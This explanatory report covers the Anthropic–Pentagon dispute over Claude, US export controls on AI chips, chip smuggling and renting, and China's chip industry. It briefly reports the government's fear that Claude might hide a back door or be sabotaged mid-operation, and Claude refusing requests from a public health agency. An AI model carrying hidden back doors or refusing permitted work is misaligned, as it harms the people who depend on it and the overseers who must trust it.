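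Both rulings can apply at once. Lin's ruling blocks the government-wide ban and Hegseth's order to contractors, although any agency may still lawfully end its own contracts with Anthropic. The Washington ruling lets the Pentagon keep Claude out of its systems and the work contractors do for it, but contractors can still use Claude for other customers.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked all the judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expected the judges to agree, because the court had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. The judges had not decided when he wrote on 20 November.

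### The government's argument and the company's

In California, the government's entire written case for the designation was Michael's four-page memo. He warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during an operation, that new data might make the model worse, and that it might contain hidden biases or back doors. The government produced no evidence that Anthropic could reach a model in use, and eventually conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose inner workings people can't inspect. Its remaining argument was that it couldn't trust the company.

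The America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the Trump administration, supported the government in Washington with a stronger argument, which doesn't depend on remote access. It said that a supplier who can withhold a critical technology, alter it or attach conditions to it puts operations at risk even if it never intends sabotage. Elected officials and the people who answer to them should decide how to fight a war, and commanders need to know that the tools they have planned around will work.

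The government gave three examples. In 2025 Claude refused requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency. Michael also stated that Anthropic's leaders told him in December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to phone the company for permission to go beyond one of the two limits. An Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation.

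Each of these is less damaging than it first sounds. The health agency was using the commercial version, and Anthropic worked with the agency to solve the problem. The phone call would have been a way to get an exception, although an officer could understandably find that unacceptable in an emergency. Amodei had told the Pentagon before the designation that Anthropic did not object to the operation.

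Anthropic defended the limits partly on technical grounds. Amodei argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough to choose targets by itself, and that surveillance law did not anticipate what AI can do with data about Americans. He accepted that the military makes military decisions, and repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. According to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*, the company now argues that the Washington ruling exposes American firms to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands.

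The Pentagon was entitled to choose a supplier without these limits, as Lin agreed, but it could have done so without calling Anthropic a security risk. Michael's friendly email and the threat to force the company to supply Claude are also hard to reconcile with a real fear of sabotage. So is the government's interest in Mythos, a model that Anthropic announced in April. The National Security Agency and NASA reportedly began using it within weeks.

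Whether the 2018 law allows the designation anyway is harder to decide because the law's wording is so broad. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, objects that the majority relied on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling, when Congress had described different threats. Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented, had called the Pentagon's actions "spectacular overreach" at the hearing in May (Whitford, 2026, *US panel weighs if Anthropic risk finding within bounds or ‘spectacular overreach’*). CCIA, a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in court, warns in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that contractors no longer know what might count as a supply chain risk. If the ruling stands, a government could use the label against any supplier whose terms it considers dangerous, including a chipmaker that limits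 how customers use its products.

The dispute also shows roughly how much the Pentagon depends on one laboratory. The Pentagon gave itself 180 days to remove Claude from its systems, and OpenAI announced a deal with it within hours of the break. So it can probably replace one laboratory in about six months, with some loss of quality, as long as others accept its terms, but it has no obvious way to replace all the laboratories.

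Anthropic estimated that bringing the ban back would cut its revenue from defence contractors and similar clients by 50 to 100%, and its total revenue for 2026 by several billion dollars. Its agreement with the Pentagon was worth at most $100 million a year, so the government's power over the company came mainly from its influence over other customers.

### Licences for foreign users

In June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to provide its two most advanced models to any foreign person, including foreigners living in the United States. Anthropic had no quick way to tell foreign users from American ones, so it switched the models off for everybody. *Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) reports that businesses and government users in allied countries lost access without warning and had no remedy in their contracts. According to a law firm's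 note cited in the paper, the department authorised release to specific trusted partners.

The apparent reason was the models' skill at hacking. An early version of Anthropic's best model had found critical security flaws in every major operating system and web browser. A government without such a model may find it harder to discover flaws in its own systems before an attacker does, which could make access to foreign AI a matter of national defence. Woodward and Rogoyski present this as more a future danger than a present one. Most successful intrusions still exploit basic failings, such as outdated software.

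They doubt that most countries could solve the problem by training frontier models themselves. The cost of the most expensive training runs grows by a factor of 2 to 3.5 each year. At that rate, a country that can pay for a tenth of a frontier training run today could pay for between 0.2% and 1.3% of one in three years if its budget stayed the same. The United States and China also together control about 90% of the computing power for frontier AI.

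Governments can more realistically control how they use models, by running them on computers in their own country, keeping their data there and deciding who has access. Woodward and Rogoyski also recommend negotiating guarantees of access, sharing the cost of computing with neighbours, training specialists, fixing ordinary security weaknesses and keeping open-weight models in reserve.

An open-weight model is the best protection against a sudden cut-off, because nobody can take back a file that a government has already downloaded. The best open-weight models are now quite capable. In July 2026, British and American government testers compared the hacking abilities of Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and the leading closed models.

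| Test | Kimi K3 | Leading closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Taking full control of a program through a known flaw, 41 tasks | 0 | About 20 |
| Average progress through a simulated company network, 32 steps | Step 17 | Step 28.5 |
| Complete takeovers of that network in ten attempts | 1 | 6 or 7 |

The testers had turned off the closed models' safeguards, so ordinary customers would get less help from them than these scores suggest. Kimi K3 scored well below them, but it would be much better than having no model. It comes from China, though, as do most of the best open-weight models, and many allied governments would hesitate to use it in sensitive systems. They would also need chips to run it. American companies design most of these chips, and the US government already controls their export.

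One order to one company doesn't show that Washington will regularly cut off its allies. The June order also affected American customers, which gives the government a reason to write the next one more carefully. Buying from several American laboratories protects allies against a commercial dispute or the failure of one company, but it could not have fully protected them against the order, because the same department could send the same letter to every laboratory.

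### China's private laboratories

China's government also relies on companies such as Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot for its best models. Researchers at CSET who studied Chinese military contract notices from 2023 and 2024 found that state-owned arms groups and research institutes won the most AI work, but that many newer private companies also won contracts. In February 2025, according to a later Reuters report, the state-owned arms maker Norinco presented a military vehicle that used DeepSeek's model.

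A public fight like Anthropic's is hard to imagine in China. A 2017 law requires organisations to support state intelligence work, and chatbots offered to the public need official approval. The state also holds small stakes that carry special rights in parts of several big technology companies. Little is known about how often officials use these powers to get AI for the armed forces, or whether companies quietly resist.

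The Chinese army may not need to ask developers for their models. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot publish the weights of many of their best models, so a military laboratory can download one, retrain it and run it on its own machines. The developer could forbid military use in the licence, but it would have no practical way to detect or stop it. Like American forces, Chinese forces still depend on commercial developers for new models.

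The larger difference is in hardware. The US and Chinese governments can both give orders to their countries' laboratories, but the US government can also give orders to its laboratories' chip suppliers, because the companies that design the leading American AI chips are subject to American law. Many Chinese laboratories still want foreign chips, and the Chinese government cannot force anyone to sell those chips.

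## How does the United States use the chip supply chain to restrict China, and has it worked?

The United States requires a government licence to sell its best AI chips to Chinese companies. The requirement covers chips made in Taiwan too, because their manufacturers use American machines and software. The United States also restricts sales to China of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and the machines that make advanced chips.

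These controls have left Chinese AI developers short of computing power, but the controls have large gaps. According to *What’s going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026), smuggled chips and chips used remotely probably make up almost half of China's AI compute. The best Chinese models are only months behind the best American ones.

### How American rules reach a factory in Taiwan

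The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security writes US export controls. Ordinary controls apply to goods that leave the United States, but an Nvidia chip may go from Taiwan to its buyer without ever touching American soil. The foreign direct product rule covers such goods. The law firm Holland & Knight (2024) explains that each version of the rule combines a list of products with a destination, a use or a set of buyers. For a chip from TSMC, a seller has to ask:

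1. Did American technology, such as design software or factory machines, help to produce the chip?
2. Is the chip powerful enough to be on the list?
3. Is it going to a listed country, use or company?

If all three answers are yes, the seller needs an American licence, even if no American company takes part in the sale. The first answer is nearly always yes, because almost every advanced chip factory uses machines from the American companies Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA. A foundry that ignored the rule would risk losing access to spare parts and new machines. In 2020 the United States used an early version of the rule against Huawei, and TSMC stopped making Huawei's chips.

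Officials can also put individual buyers on a trade blacklist called the Entity List. They added 140 organisations in December 2024, including some in Japan, South Korea and Singapore.

### Calculating total processing performance

The main test for a chip is its total processing performance, or TPP:

TPP = trillions of operations per second × bit length of each operation

Bit length is the number of binary digits the chip uses for each number. Chips process shorter numbers faster, so multiplying speed by bit length stops a designer from lowering the score just by quoting the speed for longer numbers. If the results differ between bit lengths, the highest counts.

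The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) introduced the current limits for data-centre chips. The limits use both total processing performance (TPP) and performance density, which is TPP divided by the processor's area in square millimetres. Without a density test, a company could sell several small, efficient chips in place of one large one.

| TPP | Restricted if performance density is |
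|---|---|
| 4,800 or more | Anything |
| 2,400 to 4,800 | 1.6 or more |
| 1,600 to 2,400 | 3.2 or more |

Nvidia designed the H20 to fit under these limits. Its processor is the same size as the H100's, but most of its arithmetic capacity is disabled.

| | H100 | H20 |
|---|---|---|
| Trillions of 8-bit operations per second | 1,979 | 296 |
| TPP | 1,979 × 8 = 15,832 | 296 × 8 = 2,368 |
| Performance density | 15,832 ÷ 814 = 19.4 | 2,368 ÷ 814 = 2.9 |
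| Restricted by these limits? | Yes | No |

The H20 would have needed a licence if its TPP had been only 32 points higher. But TPP measures only arithmetic speed. The H20 has 15% of the H100's TPP, yet it moves data to and from memory faster, at 4.0 terabytes a second compared with 3.35. Memory speed often limits how quickly a chip can run a finished model, so the H20 was much better for running chatbots than you would expect from its TPP.

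### Machines and memory from allied countries

The United States can't keep China from making equivalent chips itself without help from other governments, because their companies sell the necessary equipment. ASML has never delivered an EUV machine to China, because the Dutch government has withheld the licence since 2019. Japan began restricting exports of 23 types of chipmaking equipment in July 2023, and the Netherlands restricted exports of the better versions of ASML's older machines soon afterwards.

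The United States could try to force ASML to follow American export controls, since the company builds the light source for its EUV machines in San Diego. The US government has mostly negotiated instead. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls* (2024) extended American control over foreign-made machines but exempted the Netherlands, Japan and other countries with similar controls.

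South Korea got no such exemption. The same rule restricts HBM with a bandwidth of more than 2 gigabytes per second per square millimetre of package, and a stack of HBM3 has about 7. The rule covers the HBM that Samsung and SK Hynix make in South Korea because they use American machines.

Allied governments agreed to less than Washington wanted, and Chinese companies used the time between the announcement and enforcement of controls to stock up. China's share of ASML's sales rose from 14% in 2022 to 36% in 2024 as Chinese chipmakers stockpiled the older machines they could still get. Chinese companies similarly rushed to buy Samsung's high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in December 2024.

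### Four years of changes

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | Washington restricts powerful chips with fast links to other chips, and the machines for making advanced chips. Nvidia responds with the A800 and H800, which have slower links |
| October 2023 | New limits ignore link speed and cover the A800 and H800. Nvidia responds with the H20 |
| December 2024 | Washington restricts HBM and more machines |
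| January 2025 | The Biden administration issues the AI diffusion rule, a worldwide licensing system for AI chips |
| April 2025 | The Trump administration requires a licence for the H20 |
| May 2025 | It announces that it will not enforce the diffusion rule |
| July 2025 | It says it will allow H20 sales again |
| January 2026 | It opens the way to sales of the much stronger H200 |
| May 2026 | It confirms that Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries need licences too |
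| November 2026 | It restricts the renting of chips to Chinese companies abroad |

The H20 ban cost Nvidia $4.5 billion in unsold stock and orders it could not cancel. When the government reversed the ban three months later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick linked the decision to the deal over Chinese rare earth magnets. In August 2025 Nvidia agreed to give the government 15% of its H20 revenue from China. By then Beijing was discouraging companies from buying the chip, and Nvidia sold only about $50 million worth in the quarter to October.

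In December 2025 President Trump went further and announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to China in return for a 25% fee. The H200 has the same arithmetic speed as the H100, so its TPP is 6.7 times the H20's. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* put the decision into effect in January 2026. Officials had refused such licences by default, but now they would judge each application on its merits. Shipments of a chip to China could not exceed half the volume sold in the United States. The law firm Pillsbury gives the rule's upper limits as a TPP of 21,000 and a memory speed of 6,500 gigabytes a second, and the H200 is well within both.

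Nvidia had US permission to sell H200 chips to China, but in February 2026 its finance chief said that the company had not yet earned anything from selling them there and did not know whether Beijing would let them in.

The May 2026 guidance addressed chip purchases by Chinese companies' subsidiaries outside China. Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026) reports that for up to 18 months, Chinese companies may have been able to buy Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips through these subsidiaries without a licence. Trump administration officials dispute that this gap existed.

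### The rule of 16 November 2026

Until November 2026, a Chinese company that could not import an H100 could legally rent one in Malaysia, because the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had decided in 2009 and again in 2014 that giving someone remote use of a computer was not an export (the law firm Wiley, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*).

The Bureau of Industry and Security released its new rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), on 16 November and put it into force three days later. Anyone who sends advanced AI chips to a data centre anywhere in the world needs a licence if they know that it will provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent company, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. An operator that starts serving such companies later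 also needs a licence, even if it bought the chips lawfully. Data centres that were already serving them have until 17 February 2027 to get one or "face future export restrictions".

According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), "significant" means an aggregate TPP above 12,000,000. That equals about 758 Nvidia H100s, which have a TPP of 15,832 each, or about 333 of the newer B200s, which have a TPP of 36,000 each. Data centres that share work as a single system count as one.

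This limit is low for a frontier developer but still allows serious work. DeepSeek trained its V3 model in about 2.8 million chip-hours on H800s, which are roughly H100s with slower links. 758 H100s would take about five months to do the same training. A Chinese company might also rent just under the limit from several unconnected data centres. It would have difficulty splitting one training run among them but could easily run a finished model in several places.

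The rule contains three other important changes.

- **Five countries:** Exporters now need a licence to send advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever the customer is. Companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States are exempt if the exporter files reports. The commerce secretary can add more countries.
- **Foundries:** Chip factories and packaging firms must presume that an advanced processor from an unapproved designer is a restricted AI chip. The rule leaves designers in some countries fewer ways to show otherwise. TSMC had earlier made large numbers of processors that ended up with Huawei, apparently through another Chinese designer.
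- **Diffusion rule:** The bureau has formally withdrawn the Biden administration's worldwide licensing system. This also ends a planned control on exporting the weights of advanced closed models. The foreign direct product rule for AI chips remains, with its worldwide reach.

Commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose products for shoppers or posts for social media users, are exempt from the data-centre requirement. The exemption protects a large, ordinary business, but the same chips can train language models. Officials would have to rely on the data centre's operator to find out what each customer was doing.

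Starting in 2025, the diffusion rule would have restricted many overseas data centres. AsiaOne's *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026), a Reuters report, says the delay in replacing the rule let billions of dollars' worth of restricted Nvidia chips go to data centres used by Chinese AI companies.

The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the new rule, not the Commerce Department, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) reports that a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations called this unprecedented in their experience. Because the policy divides the administration, it could easily change again. The public can comment on the rule until 19 January 2027.

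### Smuggling

Nobody can count smuggled chips directly, and estimates differ enormously.

| Source of the estimate | Amount reaching China | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank | 10,000 to several hundred thousand chips, with a middle estimate of 140,000 | 2024 |
| Press investigation | About $1 billion worth | Three months to July 2025 |
| SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm | Over 1.5 gigawatts of chips | Total up to late 2026 |

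The first two estimates roughly agree. If a chip and its share of a server cost $40,000, then $1 billion buys 25,000 chips, or 100,000 a year at the same pace. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) repeats SemiAnalysis's figure, which is much higher. Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of Nvidia AI GPUs* converts that figure to as many as 1.5 million chips by assuming each uses 1,000 watts. Including its share of the server and cooling, an H100 uses more like 1,400 watts, which would make the total about 1.1 million. Several years of growing trade might explain part of the difference from the older estimates, but probably not all of it.

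Prosecutions are better evidence that chip smuggling happens than of its scale. *5G CATS* (Rajaraman, Ladd et al., 2026) describes two American cases. In August 2025, prosecutors in Los Angeles charged two Chinese nationals with sending Nvidia chips through Singapore and Malaysia for almost three years. On 1 October 2026, officers arrested the owner of Earthmade Computer, a Californian server business, in connection with more than $300 million of servers that allegedly took the same route with false paperwork. At $40,000 a chip, $300 million is equivalent to 7,500 chips, or 0.5% of 1.5 million. Authorities announced another case, involving at least $160 million of H100s and H200s, in December 2025, on the day Trump approved H200 sales to China.

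In both of Rajaraman and colleagues' cases, investigators reconstructed the chips' route from shipping and payment records long after the chips were gone. Location verification could shorten this delay. Arrests may rise because smuggling has increased or because policing has improved, so the number of arrests is weak evidence of whether controls are working.

There is now evidence that AI chips are being diverted to China, although Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in May 2025 that there was none. *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold* (Ferreira, 2026) gives a further account of how Chinese firms get round the rules. It is still unclear whether smugglers supply a few per cent of the chips Chinese developers want or a large part of them.

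Surging black-market prices suggest that Chinese buyers cannot easily get enough chips another way. *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026) reports that a rack of Nvidia's B300s had reached $2.8 million by November 2026. But rising prices can reflect growing demand as well as tighter supply, and they also encourage smugglers to take greater risks.

### Renting chips abroad

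Renting chips may have given Chinese companies as much compute as smuggling them, and most of the renting was probably legal. Grunewald reports that Megaspeed, a cloud company based in Singapore, bought at least $4.6 billion worth of Nvidia servers to rent to Alibaba and other Chinese companies. At $40,000 a chip, that is about 115,000 chips, close to the middle estimate of all the chips smuggled into China in 2024.

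American officials also suspect Megaspeed of sending chips to China. The company says it follows export rules. *US blacklists Megaspeed* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department put the company and six affiliates on the Entity List on 23 November 2026. On the same day, Nvidia reinstated Huang, who had resigned over his links with a Megaspeed employee.

Rented chips are easier to control than smuggled ones because they are in known buildings and an operator that wants more Nvidia chips has a strong reason to obey. Nvidia had already begun to limit its partners' Chinese business before the November rule, with a quota that required 51% of their business to be non-Chinese, according to Downing. ABC News' *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout* (2026) reports that Chinese technology companies expect the new restrictions to hurt their AI work.

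If Grunewald's estimate is right, stricter enforcement could make a large difference. Without the 45 of every 100 units of compute that are now smuggled or rented, Chinese developers would have 55, and any American advantage in compute would become about 1.8 times as large. The actual effect would be smaller, because they would keep most of the smuggled chips already running and would get some rental licences, which officials will judge case by case.

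### The gap in compute and the gap in models

Epoch AI's survey of large computing clusters found in May 2025 that the United States had about 75% of their combined performance and China about 15%, a ratio of five to one. The survey covered only a small part of the world's AI chips, and Chinese companies disclose less about their clusters. The survey also counted chips by location, so chips that a Chinese company rents in Malaysia don't appear in China's share. American developers probably have less than five times as much computing power available to them as Chinese developers do.

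Epoch AI also estimated, in early 2026, that the best Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of about seven months since 2023. That is less than one would expect from the difference in compute alone. Compute for frontier training runs doubles about every six months, so a country with a fifth of the compute might be expected to trail by 2.3 doublings, or about 14 months, if nothing else mattered.

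Several things could explain the difference. A country can concentrate its chips on a few training runs, so a fivefold gap between countries does not necessarily mean a fivefold gap between their best models. Chinese developers also have good researchers who publish their methods and read each other's. Averages across benchmarks can hide weak spots, such as Kimi K3's poor results in the July 2026 hacking tests.

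Distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on a stronger model's answers to many questions, also narrows the gap. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and another Chinese company, MiniMax, of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic had reasons to publicise the numbers, since it competes with these companies and supports chip controls, but it also had direct access to data on the accounts.

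Sixteen million exchanges is a lot of data for post-training but very little for pre-training. At 2,000 tokens each (a token is a word or part of one), they would total 32 billion tokens. DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion, over 450 times as many. So distillation can teach a model to reason or write code more like Claude, but it doesn't replace pre-training, which needs most of the chips.

Distillation makes the gap between American and Chinese models a poor measure of chip controls. Suppose the controls double the cost of a discovery for a Chinese laboratory, which then copies the result cheaply by distilling an American model. The two countries' models would look almost equal even though the controls had restricted chips as intended. Enforcing a ban on distillation would require different tools, such as checks on who opens accounts.

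### What would have happened without controls?

China used to account for 20 to 25% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue. If Chinese buyers had made up a similar share of the world's AI processor sales in 2025, they would have spent $40 billion to $50 billion. Packaging or memory limited production for most of that year, so Nvidia would have had to fill many of their orders with chips that went to other customers.

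Chips withheld from China can go to American buyers instead, so the controls have a larger effect than the number of chips withheld. Suppose, for illustration, that with controls American buyers get 75 of every 100 new chips, China gets 10 and everyone else gets 15. If China got 25 instead and the other shares shrank in proportion, American buyers would get 62.5, and their advantage over China would fall from 7.5:1 to 2.5:1. Some version of this trade-off applies as long as AI chips are scarce.

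The years before 2024 are a poor test of the controls because Nvidia legally sold the H800 to China until October 2023. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 of these chips, which can keep working for years. V3 mostly reflects how easy the first version of the controls was to design around, though it is often cited as proof that the controls failed.

Some people also credit the controls with making DeepSeek efficient, which is partly true, because its engineers worked hard to get around the H800's slow links. But a company with plenty of chips also has good reasons to be efficient, and would get more out of the same methods.

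China would have tried to make its own chips even without the 2022 US export controls. It set up a national chip investment fund in 2014 and a second one in 2019. The controls increased its AI companies' need for domestically made chips.

### Sell or deny?

Supporters of denying China advanced chips say that it slows both the country's armed forces and its frontier developers. The evidence that it slows developers is fairly strong, and some of the best comes from the developers themselves, who had no obvious reason to make American policy look effective. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. In December 2025 DeepSeek's report on its V3.2 model attributed gaps in the model's knowledge to having less training compute than the leading closed models. Justin Lin, who then led Alibaba's Qwen models, complained in January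 2026 that serving customers took up most of his team's computing power, while American laboratories could devote large amounts to research.

The claim that chip controls hold back China's military is weaker. In January 2024 Reuters found tenders showing that Chinese military bodies and state research institutes had bought restricted Nvidia chips after the ban, mostly in small batches. A smuggler can fill an order for ten chips far more easily than one for 50,000. The military can also download Chinese open-weight models that somebody else paid to train. Controls may still slow military AI in the long run by slowing the companies that build those models, or by limiting how many copies the military can run at once, but there is little public evidence of either effect.

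Nvidia makes two arguments for selling chips to China. The first is that Chinese developers who use Nvidia chips write their programs for Nvidia's software, which makes switching to another supplier expensive and gives the United States influence. Smuggling and renting partly support this argument. Chinese companies have paid high prices and taken legal risks to keep using Nvidia's products, so many of them do depend on the company.

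But Beijing understands this too, and its officials discouraged purchases of the H20 once Washington allowed the chip back. Sales nearly vanished. Keeping China dependent requires China's cooperation, which the United States didn't have in 2025. This kind of influence is also useful only if the United States is willing to cut off sales at some point, which Nvidia opposes. Kate Koren, a former Commerce official, told Reuters that the November revelations had put the argument for selling into question, since Nvidia and Huang had done so much to promote it. That is a fair point about the politics, but who made the argument doesn't affect whether it is sound.

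Nvidia also argues that export controls fund its Chinese competitors by sending them money that would have gone to Nvidia. Some of it clearly has gone to them. Revenue at the Chinese AI chip designer Cambricon rose about 44-fold in the first half of 2025 compared with a year earlier, to 2.9 billion yuan. But that was only about $400 million, or roughly 1% of what Chinese buyers might have spent on foreign AI chips in a year without controls. Beijing's pressure on companies to buy Chinese chips would have sent customers to Cambricon even if Nvidia had been free to sell.

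Both sides have reason to dislike what the United States did. Washington blocked H20 sales long enough to warn Chinese buyers against relying on the chip, then allowed them again, and later allowed sales of a chip 6.7 times as powerful. It restricted chip shipments but left renting the chips legal for four years. Chinese companies therefore had a strong incentive to find Chinese suppliers and, for much of that time, enough American compute to keep operating while they looked.

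Extra revenue helps a Chinese chip designer only if a factory can make its chips. If Chinese factories can expand quickly, Nvidia is right that denying China chips finances a competitor. If a lack of EUV machines and HBM holds them back, most of the money will raise prices and lengthen waits, and the restrictions will work for longer.

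## Can the United States or China build a supply chain without the other?

By about 2031 the United States could probably build frontier AI systems without Chinese chips or chipmaking machines. It would still need suppliers in Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands, and getting some minerals without China would remain a problem. China has no such group of friendly suppliers. It already makes chips that run good AI models, but it makes too few and relies heavily on foreign machines to make them.

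### What China makes and what it imports

The times in this table are rough estimates. They assume that foreign export controls stay about as strict as they are now.

| Step | Made in China | From abroad | Likely time to replace imports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip design | Huawei, Cambricon and others | Nvidia chips, often smuggled or rented | Under way for running models; beyond 2030 for the best training chips |
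| Design software | Tools for parts of the work | Synopsys, Cadence, Siemens EDA | Five years or more for advanced chips |
| Processor manufacture | 7-nanometre class, at SMIC | Until recently, processors from TSMC | Beyond 2030 for 3 nanometres |
| HBM | CXMT and XMC, in small amounts | Stockpiled and smuggled stacks | Two to four years for older types |
| Lithography | About five advanced machines a year | ASML's older machines | Five years or more; perhaps ten for EUV |
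| Etching and deposition machines | NAURA and others | The United States and Japan | Three to five years |
| Packaging | JCET, Tongfu, Huatian | Bonding machines from Europe | Three to five years |
| Raw materials | Gallium, germanium, rare earths | Helium, very pure quartz, some rare earth ore | Varies |

### Huawei's chips in 2026

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce 1.5 million Ascend AI chips in 2026, up from 800,000 in 2025. The total depends mostly on what memory the company can get.

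| Chip | Estimated output in 2026 | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower, non-HBM memory that CXMT can supply |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled foreign HBM |

About a third of the chips use foreign HBM, and only 16% use Chinese HBM. A teardown of the 910C, Huawei's best chip of 2025, also found processors from TSMC. Epoch AI expects the foreign memory stockpile to run out in 2026. Its smuggling figures are speculative because it inferred them from unusual jumps in revenue at two companies that distribute Samsung's memory.

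Huawei's 1.5 million chips have about as much computing power as 880,000 of Nvidia's H100s. Nvidia's 2026 output, an estimated 5.9 million much faster chips, is equivalent to about 23 million H100s. Huawei thus makes a quarter as many chips as Nvidia, but they provide less than 4% as much computing power, or 6% at the high end of Epoch AI's range.

Huawei's announcements reflect its ambitions fairly well but are a poor guide to which chips it delivers. In September 2025, KrASIA's *Huawei plans to double chip output in 2026* reported a target of 600,000 910Cs, which is 40% more than Epoch AI now expects. But Huawei will probably make more chips overall than it planned then, because it designed the 950PR around memory it could buy. Peddie's *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (2026) reports that the company has since moved up the training version of its next chip, the Ascend 960, by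 nine months. At the event where it announced this change, Huawei admitted that supply could not keep up with demand.

### Running models and training them

A chatbot answers in two stages. It first processes the whole question at once, which takes a lot of arithmetic. It then writes the answer one token at a time, and the chip has to fetch the model's weights from memory again for each token. Huawei built the 950PR for the first stage, where slow memory matters less, and keeps its scarce high-bandwidth memory (HBM) for the 950DT, which handles the second.

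Huawei's 950DT does about half as much arithmetic as an H100, a chip from 2022, but moves data to and from memory slightly faster. Epoch AI assumes a price of around $20,000, compared with $40,000 for Nvidia's B300. At those prices the two chips offer the same memory speed per dollar, but the B300 offers more than three times the arithmetic. Huawei recently raised the 950DT's price by 60%, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026), so the 950DT may now offer less memory speed per dollar than the B300.

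DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 of these chips in Inner Mongolia to run its models, half of Epoch AI's estimate of the year's production. The Straits Times reports that leading Chinese laboratories still train mostly on Nvidia chips. DeepSeek tried to train a model called R2 on Ascend chips with help from Huawei engineers, but never completed a training run and went back to Nvidia.

Training is harder because thousands of chips have to exchange results constantly, so one slow link or software fault can hold up all of them. Huawei tries to make up for weak chips by connecting many more of them. Its new system joins 8,192, while Nvidia's standard rack joins 72. However, all the chips in Nvidia's rack can use their full connection speed at once, whereas traffic between distant Huawei chips shares links that may be congested. Huawei has not published measurements of how much this slows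 training.

It would be wrong to conclude that nobody can train a large model on Chinese chips. Huawei reported in April 2025 that it had trained Pangu Ultra, a model with 135 billion parameters, on 13.2 trillion tokens using 8,192 Ascend chips. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter per token, so:

6 × (1.35 × 10¹¹) × (1.32 × 10¹³) ≈ 1.1 × 10²⁵ operations

That is just above the EU's threshold for systemic risk, but it was well below the largest American training runs of the time, which have kept growing since. China's problem is getting enough chips with good enough software to train at the frontier.

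### SMIC's output and yield

SMIC could make the equivalent of 1.12 million 200-millimetre wafers a month at the end of September 2026, according to *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives* (Tao, 2026), an article in China's state-run Global Times. That equals about 500,000 of the 300-millimetre wafers used for AI chips, and most of this capacity makes older kinds of chips.

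Estimates of China's advanced chip capacity differ widely. Nikkei Asia's *China aims for fivefold increase in advanced chip output* puts current output at under 20,000 wafers, presumably a month. The target is 100,000 within one to two years, and one source mentioned another 500,000 by 2030. In 2025, SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* forecast 60,000 a month in 2026 at SMIC alone. Part of the difference may come from comparing output with capacity. Another foundry, Hua Hong, may add several thousand wafers a month by the end of 2026, according to heise online's *China's #2 chipmaker reportedly starts 7nm production*.

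SMIC doesn't publish its yield, the share of its chips that work. TechInsights' *Can China even build data center AI chips?* (2026) examined a phone processor made with SMIC's best process, N+3, and predicted that yields would be too low for the much larger chips used in data centres. Yet Epoch AI and Nikkei Asia report that Huawei's newest Ascend chips use N+3.

Both could be right if Huawei is willing to throw away a lot of silicon. Defects land on a wafer more or less at random, so a larger die is more likely to contain one. Epoch AI gives the example of a 137 mm² phone processor with a yield of 70%. For other sizes on the same process:

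share that work = 0.7^(area in mm² ÷ 137)

| Die | Area | Share that work |
|---|---|---|
| Phone processor | 137 mm² | 70% |
| Half of an Ascend 950 | 400 mm² | 35% |
| Half of an Ascend 910C | 665 mm² | 18% |
| Close to the largest printable die | 800 mm² | 12% |

This probably explains why Huawei made the dies of the 950 smaller than those of the 910C.

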